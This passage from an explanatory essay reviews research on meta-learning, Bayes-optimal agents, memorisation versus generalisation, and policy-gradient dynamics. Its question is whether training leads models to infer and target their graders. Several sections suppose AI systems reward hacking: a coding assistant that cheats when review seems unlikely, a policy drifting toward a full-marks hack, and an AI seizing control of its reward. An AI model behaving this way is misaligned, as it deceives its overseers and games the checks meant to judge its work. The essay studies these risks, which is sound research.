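They also adapted a 1949 experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. The network instead chose between two photographs on a simulated screen, one of which was randomly selected as the rewarded photograph for that episode. Choosing it earned 1 point and choosing the other lost 1 point. Successful networks guessed on the first round and chose correctly from the second round onwards, even with photographs that had never appeared in training. Because the rewarded photograph was selected at random, the networks must have learned something like "find out which picture is rewarded and choose it". Even with the best settings, only 43% of runs with the larger network and 26% with the smaller one reached that level.

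### Why training favours Bayesian predictions

Pedro Ortega and colleagues gave a general explanation of these results in 2019. Its main claim, as Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues summarise it in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), is that training on randomly drawn tasks estimates the same average that defines Bayes-optimality, so an agent that fully optimises the training objective is Bayes-optimal by construction.

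The reasoning is simplest for prediction. Suppose a network sees a series of coin flips and has to give a probability for each possible result of the next one. Every series uses a new coin with an unknown bias $\theta$. The network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the result that occurred. For all the training series that start with the same flips $h$, the average penalty is

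$$L(h)=-\sum_x P(x\mid h)\,\log \pi(x\mid h)$$

where $x$ is the next result and $\pi(x\mid h)$ is the network's probability for it. This average is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the true frequencies:

$$\pi(x\mid h)=P(x\mid h)=\sum_\theta P(x\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid h)$$

The right-hand side is a Bayesian prediction. It averages the probability of $x$ over the possible biases, weighting each bias by how likely it is after the flips in $h$. If all biases are equally common and the network has seen three heads and one tail, the best prediction for heads is two thirds, because heads comes next in two thirds of the training series that start that way. The network only has to predict well and does not need to be told about biases or Bayes' rule.

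Ortega and colleagues also argued that training would build Bayesian updating into the network's memory, so that its internal state would track *sufficient statistics*, the quantities that summarise everything relevant in the past. For the coin, these are the numbers of heads and tails.

Decisions are more complicated. Conjecture's post gives the formula that, on Ortega and colleagues' analysis, a trained agent comes to approximate:

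$$P(a_t\mid h)=\int P(a_t\mid \psi,h)\,P(\psi\mid h)\,d\psi$$

Here $\psi$ is the hidden task and $P(a_t\mid\psi,h)$ is the probability that $a_t$ is the right action if the task is $\psi$. The post sketches how a network might compute this by picking a few likely tasks, working out the best action in each, and combining the answers, weighted by how likely each task is. Its author thinks this looks like planning and so expects larger agents trained this way to learn to plan, but offers only weak evidence that they do.

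An agent that follows the formula literally chooses each action with the probability that it is the right one, which is called posterior sampling. The formula therefore fits an agent that learns to imitate an expert who knows the task, but it does not describe the best policy for an agent that learns from reward.

### Comparing trained networks with the optimum

Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind tested both of Ortega's claims on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks, of which three used coins, three used a random draw with three possible outcomes, and four used numbers from exponential or normal distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and tasks of the same kind differed mainly in which hidden values were common.

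The networks were small and recurrent, with an encoding layer, a memory layer and an output layer. Each layer had 32 units for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandits. Training took 10 million steps for the prediction tasks and 100 million for the bandits, and the researchers trained ten networks on each task.

For prediction, Mikulik and colleagues gave the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor the same observations and measured how far apart their probabilities were at each step, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the probabilities are identical. They added this up over the 20 steps and averaged it over 500 episodes. For bandits, they compared average rewards instead, because two optimal players may pull different arms when the arms look equally good. By both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. In the paper's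 examples, networks trained on 20-step episodes also continued to behave well up to 30 steps.

They then followed ten networks, which started with different random weights, through training. The networks behaved differently at first, but all moved towards the Bayes-optimal policy and stayed near it. The researchers describe that policy as a *fixed point* of training, meaning that training stops changing a network's behaviour once it gets there. The networks mastered some parts of the episode before others, so a network partway through training could be close to optimal at some steps and far from it at others.

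Memory made a large difference. Replacing the recurrent network with one that saw only a fixed window of recent steps sharply reduced performance when the window was short. On some tasks, a window as long as the whole episode nearly matched the recurrent network. On others, performance levelled off below that of the recurrent network, even though the long window contained all the relevant information. This suggests that a network may not learn to use evidence well even when it has access to all of it.

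### Do the networks hold beliefs?

Two agents can give the same answers for different reasons, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal computations. They used the idea of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that the two machines then move through corresponding states and give the same outputs. If each machine can simulate the other, they are doing equivalent computations.

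For a coin task, the Bayes-optimal agent's state is two numbers, the counts of heads and tails (plus starting values that represent the prior). The network's state has 64 numbers. The researchers first compressed the network's state to as many dimensions as the optimal agent's state, between two and four. This kept 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' states. They then trained a small additional network to translate between the two kinds of state and tested it on 500 unseen episodes.

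Translating the trained network's states into the optimal agent's states worked well on all the tasks. The translated states were close to the optimal agent's real ones, and applying the optimal agent's rule for choosing outputs to them gave nearly the same outputs as the network. Translating in the other direction did not always work. When the researchers put the optimal agent's translated states into the network, the network's outputs sometimes differed noticeably from the optimal agent's.

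Mikulik and colleagues think the networks stored more information than they needed. The optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because both contain two heads and one tail. A network may end in a different state after each, because training does not reward it for merging them. No translation can then turn the optimal agent's single state into both of the network's states. The method may also have added error by filling in the missing dimensions of the network's state with average values.

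In a control experiment on the bandit tasks, the researchers could translate the states of untrained networks into those of the optimal agent about as well as the states of trained ones. They suspect that a large random network turns every history into a distinct state, so the counts can be recovered from it even though the network does nothing with them. Recovering the counts from a network's state is therefore weak evidence that the network uses them. If a trained network's state contains the counts and the network already behaves like the optimal agent, the outputs will also match after translation almost automatically. Translating in the opposite direction is a harder test, because the network's own output layer has to respond correctly to a state built from the counts alone. The results of that test were mixed.

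The experiments therefore support Ortega's claim about behaviour more strongly than the claim about internal computation. The trained networks acted on the right probabilities, and their internal states contained the information needed to compute them, but also information that an ideal agent would discard. The behavioural result matters most for the Bayes-optimality argument, because a system can adapt to its grader without storing a neat table of probabilities.

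### Whether the optimum is unique

Behaviour could still reveal an agent's beliefs if only one set of beliefs were consistent with optimal behaviour. In *The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ran Wei finds that this condition holds for prediction tasks. Among agents that predict by Bayesian reasoning from some model of how the data arise, only the one with the correct model minimises the prediction penalty.

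Wei tried to extend the proof to reinforcement learning and could not. Policy-gradient algorithms raise the probability of each action in proportion to the reward the agent expects to follow it. This resembles prediction with rewards as weights, but the agent is partly predicting its own actions, and the weights break the inequality that the proof for prediction depends on. Wei's version of the belief-based policy is also close to posterior sampling, which he notes may be worse than planning with the full belief.

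The deeper obstacle is that different combinations of beliefs and rewards can produce the same actions. For the coding assistant, honest work is the better choice whenever the chance of review is above about 0.36. An assistant that puts the chance at 0.53 and one that puts it at 0.9 therefore both do honest work and get the same training score, whereas a prediction task would penalise the second for its error. Wei points out that the same ambiguity prevents researchers from recovering an agent's reward function from its behaviour, even with unlimited data.

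None of this changes the theorem about the best policy, but it does limit what a network's high score can tell us about its beliefs. Wei's analysis also suggests that such beliefs would form when training gives an agent the most reason to model its environment. This happens when its belief about the task changes a lot and much reward is at stake, which tends to be early in an episode.

### The dispute over inner learning algorithms

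In 2020, Adam Scholl published notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, the director of neuroscience research at DeepMind and a co-author of Wang and colleagues' work. Botvinick described how the researchers had trained a network with one learning algorithm and were surprised when a second appeared inside it. He thought this would happen under very general conditions, much like those Conjecture's post later listed. Scholl took this as a fairly clear example of *mesa-optimisation*, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser and might have goals of its own. He found it alarming, and considered it tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce such systems.

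Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, replied that the result followed from basic theory. If an agent cannot see which arm gives the most reward, a good policy has to depend on the agent's past observations, and such a policy will look as though it learns. Shah accepted that learning took place in the network's activations while its weights stayed fixed, and he was willing to call this a separate learning algorithm. But he objected to people changing their views about AI risk because of a result that the theory already predicted.

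Scholl answered that the researchers had been surprised despite their experience in machine learning. Another participant sided with Shah and added that the experiments gave no evidence about the internal structure of the networks. A third thought that a simple habit, such as usually choosing the picture that had recently been rewarded, could solve the Harlow task without searching or comparing options. Someone else replied that the networks were tracking the statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution, which such a habit would not do. Mikulik and colleagues tested this last claim, and their results support it for small tasks, with the reservations about internal states given above.

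Shah's reply almost defends the third step of the Bayes-optimality argument, since it treats adapting to a hidden scoring rule as the ordinary consequence of partial information. It does not support Scholl's worry about goals. A network that finds the rewarded arm and pulls it has adapted to a scoring rule, but it may have no goal beyond what a rule for choosing arms requires.

### Changing what counts as optimal

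Bayes-optimal agents care only about the average reward. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, showed that a changed training procedure can produce agents that care about other things as well. They illustrate the difference with two boxes of marbles. A draw from one box always pays 0, and a draw from the other pays 0 on average but sometimes wins or loses. A Bayes-optimal agent has no preference between them, while a risk-averse agent takes the certain 0. They write the value that a simple *risk-sensitive* agent gives to an option as

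$$Q=\text{mean reward}+\beta\times\text{variance of the reward}$$

The agent avoids risk if $\beta$ is negative, seeks it if $\beta$ is positive, and is Bayes-optimal if $\beta$ is 0.

Grau-Moya and colleagues changed how the agent's experience was generated, rather than building a value of $\beta$ into the agent, so that the environment seemed to anticipate what the agent would do. For example, if another agent in training can foresee its plans and help them succeed, the trained agent later takes more risks than average outcomes justify. The researchers also trained agents to respond to *ambiguity*, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. These agents received predictions from several models, which tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, and learned from experience how to act when they did. The researchers report that the resulting agents became sensitive to risk and to ambiguity.

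Training still optimised the agents for a score, but the score came from a modified process, so the best policy for that process differed from the Bayes-optimal policy for the original tasks. Predictions about real systems therefore depend on an accurate description of how the training experience arose. For example, a coding assistant trained with reviewers who look harder at unusual solutions might learn a caution that a calculation based only on the tasks and their graders would miss.

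### How far the results carry over to language models

These comparisons all used recurrent networks with well under a thousand units per layer. Language models use transformers, which look back over the text in their context instead of compressing it into a fixed-size state. Conjecture cites a transformer trained on many tasks, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent of 2023, which adapted quickly to tasks it had not seen. Quick adaptation is weaker evidence than a match with the optimum, but nobody can calculate the optimum for complicated tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the work leading to that agent, describes the Bayes-optimal balance between exploring and exploiting as an implicit goal of the training objective, but this leaves open how closely a large transformer approaches that balance. Mikulik and colleagues expect their findings to hold qualitatively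 for many kinds of system, but they tested only recurrent networks.

The small experiments also used fixed families of tasks. In Mikulik and colleagues' tasks, an agent could summarize everything it needed to remember in two to four numbers, and the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. The hidden part of a coding task includes what the tests check, what a reviewer likes and which errors the grader contains, and no short list of numbers covers all of that. A user's request after training may also come from outside the training distribution, where the networks trained on correlated arms did badly.

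The bandit networks received their reward as an input after every action, so learning to use that input was the most direct way to raise their score. A coding assistant that sees only cues can learn how they relate to the score only over many episodes, through changes to its weights. The networks trained on prediction tasks were more like the assistant in one respect, because they inferred a hidden quantity from observations without ever seeing their penalty. But the penalty followed the same rule in every episode, so they had no scoring rule to infer.

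The match also depended on thorough training. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states that a trained network can approximate the Bayes-optimal policy only if the network is expressive enough to represent it and the training procedure can find the global optimum. Mikulik and colleagues give nearly the same conditions and say that either may fail in more complex cases. They trained their bandit networks for 100 million steps on a game with two arms and 20 pulls. In Duan and colleagues' 50-armed game, the network was expressive enough, but the training procedure did not find the global optimum.

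Wang's small networks had to learn from scratch that rewards carry information, but language models start reinforcement learning after training on a vast amount of text and can already adapt to what is in their context. Conjecture's post treats this ability as the same phenomenon seen in the small networks. A language model can read a test file and say what it checks, so reinforcement learning may only need to strengthen the habit of acting on it.

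## Finite sets of training tasks: memorising or inferring

The networks in the bandit experiments trained on newly drawn bandits, so memorising old ones helped little. A company that trains a coding assistant has a finite list of tasks, and the assistant may attempt each one many times. The policy with the highest average score on that list can differ from the policy that would do best on new tasks.

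In the earlier example with two scorers, an assistant that reads the style guide averages 0.882 over 100 coding tasks. Suppose that these 100 projects are the whole training list, that each has a distinctive name, and that each always has the same scorer. An assistant could then learn which names go with the reviewer, so it would know the scorer every time and average 0.98. Each prompt $x$ now occurs with only one rule, so in the formula for the best answer, the share $p(R\mid x)$ is 1 for that rule and nothing is left to infer. An assistant that stored a full-marks answer for each project would do better still, without thinking about scorers.

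On a 101st project, this assistant has no name to look up, while the assistant that reads style guides would do as well as before on new projects from the same source. The search for a hidden goal in *VariBAD* illustrates the difference. According to *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (2021), an agent that is Bayes-optimal for its training tasks gives equal probability to each goal location it was trained on and explores only those locations until it finds the goal.

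### A transformer between two optima

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which of the two policies a transformer learns. They chose linear regression because they could calculate both optima exactly.

Each task was a hidden vector $\mathbf w$ of eight numbers. A sequence contained up to 16 examples, each with an input $\mathbf x$ and an output $y=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+\text{noise}$, and the transformer predicted each output from the examples before it. Researchers call this adaptation to examples in the prompt *in-context learning*. Before training, the researchers drew $M$ task vectors from a normal distribution and kept them fixed. Every training sequence used one of these vectors with new inputs and noise, so the network saw the same tasks repeatedly but never the same sequence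 twice.

The best predictor for the list compares the examples with each known task and averages the tasks that fit:

$$\hat{\mathbf w}=\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i\,\mathbf w^{(i)},\qquad q_i\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j-\mathbf w^{(i)}\cdot\mathbf x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and the weights $q_i$ are the probabilities that a Bayesian would give to the known tasks. The best predictor for the whole normal distribution is *ridge regression*, a standard method that estimates the vector from the examples alone:

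$$\hat{\mathbf w}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf y$$

where $X$ and $\mathbf y$ collect the inputs and outputs seen so far.

Suppose each task is defined by one number, its slope, and the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3. One noisy example is often enough to tell these apart, so the list-optimal predictor soon predicts almost perfectly, while ridge regression needs several examples to get a good estimate. If the examples come from a line with slope 5, ridge regression gets close to 5, but the list-optimal predictor settles on 3 however many examples it sees.

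With 64 or fewer tasks on the list, the transformer matched the list-optimal predictor on the training tasks and did badly on new ones. With longer lists, it diverged from that predictor. It did much better on new tasks, but its error on the training tasks was higher than the lowest achievable.

The researchers then trained the transformer on more sequences from the same list. This should bring it closer to the list optimum, and it did up to a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. On longer lists, the transformer moved closer to ridge regression instead. Undertraining seems an unlikely cause, since the basic run on a list of 32,768 tasks included about 3,900 sequences per task. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it for four times as long did not change that threshold.

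The network might still have worked from its list but remembered the tasks imprecisely. To test this, the researchers blurred the list-optimal predictor by spreading probability around each known task, and chose the amount of blurring that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed the blurred predictor.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised it, while widening the larger one had no effect. The threshold was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks when each task was described by 8, 16 and 32 numbers, so it grew in proportion to the size of the task description.

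That is far better than the available guarantees. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, asked how many training tasks are enough for near-Bayes-optimal behaviour on new ones. Their method estimates the task distribution by placing a smooth bump of probability on each training task, and then finds the best policy for the estimate. If tasks vary along $d$ dimensions and the distribution is smooth enough, the expected shortfall from the optimum is at most a constant times

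$$\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{1/(2+d)}$$

for $n$ training tasks. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this limit takes 8 times as many tasks when $d=1$ and 4,096 times as many when $d=10$. The formula gives an upper limit on the shortfall, and an actual network may do much better, as the transformer did. Rimon and colleagues also point out that many task collections vary along only a few dimensions, even when the environments themselves are complicated.

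### Why "non-Bayesian", and what it does to the argument

Raventós and colleagues call the transformer's behaviour on long lists non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayes-optimal predictor for the tasks it trained on. Ridge regression is also a Bayesian method, but its prior is the normal distribution from which the researchers drew the list. The network was trained only on tasks from the list, and its training objective did not favour the normal distribution over the list.

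This is a difficulty for the literal form of the Bayes-optimality argument, whose fourth step is that stronger training brings a policy closer to the best policy. In this experiment, the network that could handle unknown tasks was not optimal for its training set, and on long lists more training made it resemble ridge regression more closely while its training error rose. Optimality on the training tasks therefore does not by itself imply that a network will infer unfamiliar scoring rules. The argument also needs the premise that networks trained on long enough lists settle on a general method even though a specialised one would score higher. The theorem does not support that premise, though the experiment does for regression with small transformers.

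This helps critics less than it might seem, because the list-optimal predictor also infers. Its weights $q_i$ are a belief state over the known tasks. A coding assistant that had memorised its graders in this sense would still use the cues to work out which familiar grader it probably faced, and write for that one. A list of a hundred thousand coding tasks may contain only a handful of kinds of grader, and memorising the kinds is much easier than memorising the tasks. An assistant can therefore adjust its work to whichever familiar grader seems to apply without replaying memorised answers or inferring anything new.

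### Generalising first and memorising later

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied how the choice between the two solutions changes during training. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task, and on a game in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and must predict the next one. In all three, networks behaved either like a *memorising predictor*, whose prior covers only the training tasks, or like a *generalising predictor*, whose prior is the source distribution. When the list of training tasks was of medium length, networks generalised at first and memorised after longer training.

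The researchers explain this as a trade-off between fitting the training data and keeping the solution simple. In a slightly simplified form, their formula is

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

where $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex it is. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the formula to the networks, along with a third constant that sets how heavily complexity counts. When $\eta$ is far below zero, the network generalises, and when it is far above zero, the network memorises. In between, its predictions are a weighted average of the two.

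Early in training $N$ is small, so the simpler solution wins. The first term then grows until it overtakes the second. A longer list delays this, because the memorising predictor has more tasks to store and its advantage in loss shrinks. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^*=\Big(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would make the general solution last four times as long. The networks showed this faster-than-proportional growth. With only three fitted constants, the formula also predicted the networks' outputs well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 on regression (1 would be a perfect match).

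Wurgaft and colleagues, unlike Raventós and colleagues, found that the network moved slowly towards memorising even on long lists of tasks. The earlier threshold may therefore mark the length beyond which the switch to memorising takes longer than anyone trained. Wurgaft and colleagues allow that the switch may never happen if the list is so long that the memorising and inferring predictors give nearly the same answers. They also found that wider networks memorise more, which their formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity. If that trend continued to the size of a language model, such a model could memorise lists that these transformers did not, though the experiments came nowhere near that scale.

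They also object to the label "non-Bayesian". They argue that, for a learner with a bias towards simple solutions, the general solution can be the Bayes-optimal one to learn from the training data, even though it does not minimise the training loss. On this view the general solution can still be called Bayesian, but the Bayes-optimality argument then depends on the biases of networks rather than on the task distribution.

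Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, propose that the general solution does become permanent when the list of training tasks is long enough. Their tasks were random processes with ten states, in which the current state sets the probabilities of the next. A two-layer transformer trained on a short list memorised it. On a list of medium length, the network generalised for a while and then memorised. Gibson and colleagues traced both solutions inside the network. The general solution predicts the next state from what followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The memorising solution builds up a summary of which known process produced the sequence and retrieves that process's stored probabilities. It needs a shorter sequence to predict well, so its training loss is lower.

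The general phase lasted longer as the number of training processes, $K$, increased. Its length was roughly proportional to $1/(K_2-K)^2$, which grows without bound as $K$ approaches $K_2$. Gibson and colleagues infer that $K_2$ is a second threshold, beyond which the network cannot reliably store the processes and generalises indefinitely. They call the indefinite generalisation a hypothesis because it rests on extending this curve.

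*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that generalising is a form of underfitting. On its analysis, the general solution is approximately the memorising solution with only its simplest terms kept. A network on its way to memorising learns those terms first, so it passes close to the general solution. If that holds more widely, a model trained harder on the same tasks would eventually lose the ability to infer, and strong training would favour grader inference only as long as developers kept adding tasks.

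Memorising does not completely erase the general solution. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports on a small transformer that learned regression in context and then overfitted to its training tasks. The memorised information lay in directions of the weights that barely affect the network's output, and removing it closed about half the gap between the overfitted network's performance on new tasks and its earlier best.

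Developers could also avoid a fixed list of tasks by generating new ones throughout training. In the classification training described in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), every prompt had its own randomly generated classes, making about 410 million sets of classes, too many to store in the weights. In the same study, when a network could solve a task either from the prompt or from memory, its accuracy on new prompts was high at first and then slowly declined.

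These experiments trained networks to predict, with errors measured against a known right answer. Reinforcement learning on language models also allows memorising, according to *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that a policy can be optimal for the usual training objective if it just outputs the answers it found during training, with no incentive to reconsider them. In a toy test, a model earned a reward only if it repeated a symbol from the prompt exactly three times, and the test symbols differed from the training symbols. Standard reinforcement learning memorised the training solutions and failed on the new symbols. The paper's alternative method, which treats several candidate answers as hypotheses and drops those that conflict with the feedback, found the rule.

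### Guessing what is in a picture

A second effect of training on limited tasks is that a task with nothing hidden becomes one with something hidden when the agent meets new cases. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show this with a guessing game in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and chooses one of ten labels. The episode ends with no penalty if the agent is right, but otherwise it loses a point and guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times.

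The picture determines the label, so the best policy for the game gives the correct label at once. An agent trained on 10,000 pictures can learn those labels perfectly but will misread some new pictures. Suppose that, given everything in the training data, a new picture has a 60% chance of being a shirt, 30% of being a coat and 10% of being a dress. An agent that always says "shirt" makes 20 mistakes if the picture isn't a shirt, so it averages 8. An agent that says "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" averages 0.5.

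Process of elimination is the optimal strategy here. If the label tried in position $T$ is the right one, the agent makes $T-1$ mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes is the sum over labels of $p\,(T-1)$, where $p$ is the label's probability. The sum is smallest when the agent tries the most probable labels first. An agent that cannot remember its earlier guesses should guess at random, with chances proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. In the clothing example, such an agent makes about 1.7 mistakes on average if the game has no time limit.

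Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method. On a new picture, the agent either guessed the label correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. They compared it with an agent that guessed randomly after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN agent did worst on new ones. The agent gained nothing in training from a good second guess once its first guesses were right.

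The researchers describe the situation at test time as an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable decision process whose hidden part comes from the agent's ignorance. At the start of each episode, one environment $\mathcal M$ is drawn from all those consistent with the training data $\mathcal D$, and the agent does not learn which. They prove that a policy's expected score on new cases equals its score in this process:

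$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal M\sim P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\big]$$

The best policy for new cases therefore adapts to what happens during the episode, even if every training case was fully visible. Inferring something about the grader would help the coding assistant on unfamiliar projects, even if every training prompt had named its grader. But training to the optimum on the listed projects does not push the assistant to learn this inference.

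The paper's other example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reinforcement learning favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would work better. A coding assistant that recognises its training projects by name is like the robot following the map, and opening the configuration file is like looking through the windows.

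A policy can also be the best one in nearly every possible environment and still be a bad choice overall. In an example from the paper's proofs, an action earns 1 point in most possible environments and loses many points in the rest. If the environments where it loses points have a combined probability of 1% and the loss is 200 points, always taking the action loses about 1 point per step on average, and an agent that takes it at random half the time loses half as much. By the same reasoning, an assistant that is 99% sure nobody will review its code should still work honestly if a reviewer would penalise cheating heavily enough.

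The researchers' method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training tasks and penalises them for disagreeing, which discourages them from relying on details of a few tasks. They tested it on four games with program-generated levels, training on 200 levels and testing on new ones. It did better than a standard algorithm on three games and equally well on the fourth. When they cut one maze game to 50 training levels, the standard algorithm got worse on new levels during training until it did worse than the random policy it started from.

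The guessing game exaggerates the problem for language models in one respect. The network that chose the labels received only the picture, not its earlier guesses, so it could not rule out labels it had already tried. A coding assistant has its failed attempts in its context, and it was trained on a great deal of text in which people try something else after an error. Its ability to adapt may survive reinforcement learning that does not reward adapting, though it may also gradually weaken.

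### How many environments developers use

People who expect grader-seeking can reply that this problem is specific to small experiments. They might argue that frontier training covers so many varied tasks that only a general method is practical, much as variety favours reasoning about reward in Meinke's toy model. Some developers have published relevant figures.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning for coding across about 120,000 environments. The developers report that this training also improved the model on other kinds of task, including mathematics and general reasoning. Replaying stored coding solutions would not make a model better at mathematics, so the result counts against pure memorising. It shows that some skill carried over, but not that the model learned to infer its graders.

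A developer can have many more tasks than it uses for training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model whose developers had 2,201,439 tasks across 147 environments and trained on 30,509 distinct tasks, or 1.4%. The number of tasks used is close to the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, but the match is not meaningful. Their threshold changed with the complexity of the tasks and, for small networks, with the size of the network, and a coding task takes far more numbers to describe than the eight needed for each of their tasks.

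Many tasks can also share one kind of grader. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a method for building millions of coding environments, in which the reward for reinforcement learning is a pass or a fail from an evaluation script. Training with this reward raised one mid-sized model's score from about 32% to 42% on a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages. The scripts check different things, so a policy still gains from working out what each one is likely to test, but not from working out whether its grader is a script, a reviewer or a reward model, because it is always a script. Knowing how many tasks a system was trained on is therefore not enough to know how many kinds of grader it had to tell apart.

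*Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) similarly warns that the size of its own collection, about 15,000 environments from 146 software libraries, is a poor guide to how much behaviour differs between environments, because some libraries contain many closely related tasks. In small experiments, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, which covered either a narrow or a wide range of directions. The results suggest that whether a model generalises depends on both the number of tasks and the width of the range.

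Few studies have tested this directly on agents built from language models, and their results point to smaller effects than the reply assumes. *CUA-Gym* (2026) compared models trained on 10 and on 80 simulated websites with the same total amount of data, and found a modest benefit from the extra websites. The models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) used reinforcement learning, and in its preliminary experiments agents got worse in environments they had not trained on while their scores in the training environments rose. The paper describes narrow training as typical, because environments that can supply rewards are hard to build at scale. The decline resembles the switch from generalising to memorising in small transformers, but a model can lose general skills for other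 reasons. The experiments also measured success at tasks, not whether the agents were working out how each task was scored.

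## Why training may stop short of the optimal policy

The fourth step of the argument holds that stronger training brings a policy closer to the best one for its tasks. A finite list of tasks changes which policy is best, but even with an endless supply of varied tasks, training could fall short of the best policy. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well among the things the system tries, so it finds the best policy only if the system tries the right things often enough.

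### Reinforcement acts on what the system tries

Developers mostly train language models with *policy-gradient* methods. The system makes several attempts at a task, the grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a 2026 post from a group that does alignment research, reduces this to a choice among a few actions. Each action $i$ has a number $\theta_i$, and the policy chooses it with probability

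$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Following the gradient of the average reward changes each number at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the action's reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. The factor in brackets measures how much better than average the action is. The factor $\pi_i$ is how often the policy takes it, so an excellent action that the policy almost never takes gains very slowly.

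In one of Geodesic's examples, an AI can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack gets full marks on all of them, so the average reward is 0.8 for honest work and 1 for hacking. If these are the only two actions, the odds of hacking grow about 25 times faster, in proportional terms, when the policy hacks in half of its attempts than when it hacks in 1%. A policy that starts by hacking in 0.1% of attempts takes about nine times as long to reach half as one that starts at 1%. With exact gradients, the policy always ends up at the action with the highest reward. A policy that rarely hacks at the start learns honest work first, then drifts towards the hack if training goes on long enough. So step 4 holds in this idealised model, but a developer who stops training at the usual time might never see the policy reach the hack.

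Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, and an action that does not occur in them gets no direct reinforcement. A behaviour that comes up once in a million attempts has about a 90% chance of never occurring in 100,000. When Geodesic simulated small samples, runs with the same starting policy ended with different policies, depending on which actions came up in the first few steps. If two actions earned the same reward, an early lead for one of them tended to grow.

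Unlike this model, a neural network uses the same weights for all its behaviour. Rewarding an assistant for reading a failing test may also make it more likely to open a configuration file, even if it never opened one in training. This spillover can lead a network to behaviour it has not tried, but not necessarily towards the best policy.

### Convergence theorems and dangerous experiments

The theorems that guarantee an optimal result assume that the learner takes every possible action into account. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that real systems will not explore this fully, because an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. He gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration would pass the drug's value back from state to state until the best current action was to go and get it. People do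 not behave this way, because they never try most of what the world offers. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to such agents "even in spirit".

Paul Christiano disagreed in the discussion under Turner's post. He expects a policy that chooses whatever seems likely to earn reward to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to select the reward-seeking policy over time. He argued that incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, replied that reward and task completion might go together in the first few training examples, and the agent might come to want the task done before it met a case where they diverge. Lukas Finnveden thought this could happen if divergences were rare and large, such as an AI seizing control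 of its reward. He found it less plausible if small divergences were always present, as when people rate the answers and the AI can nearly always do slightly better by considering what they will like. Byrnes granted that a slightly higher reward helps, but noted that other influences on training, such as penalties that favour some solutions over others, can outweigh it.

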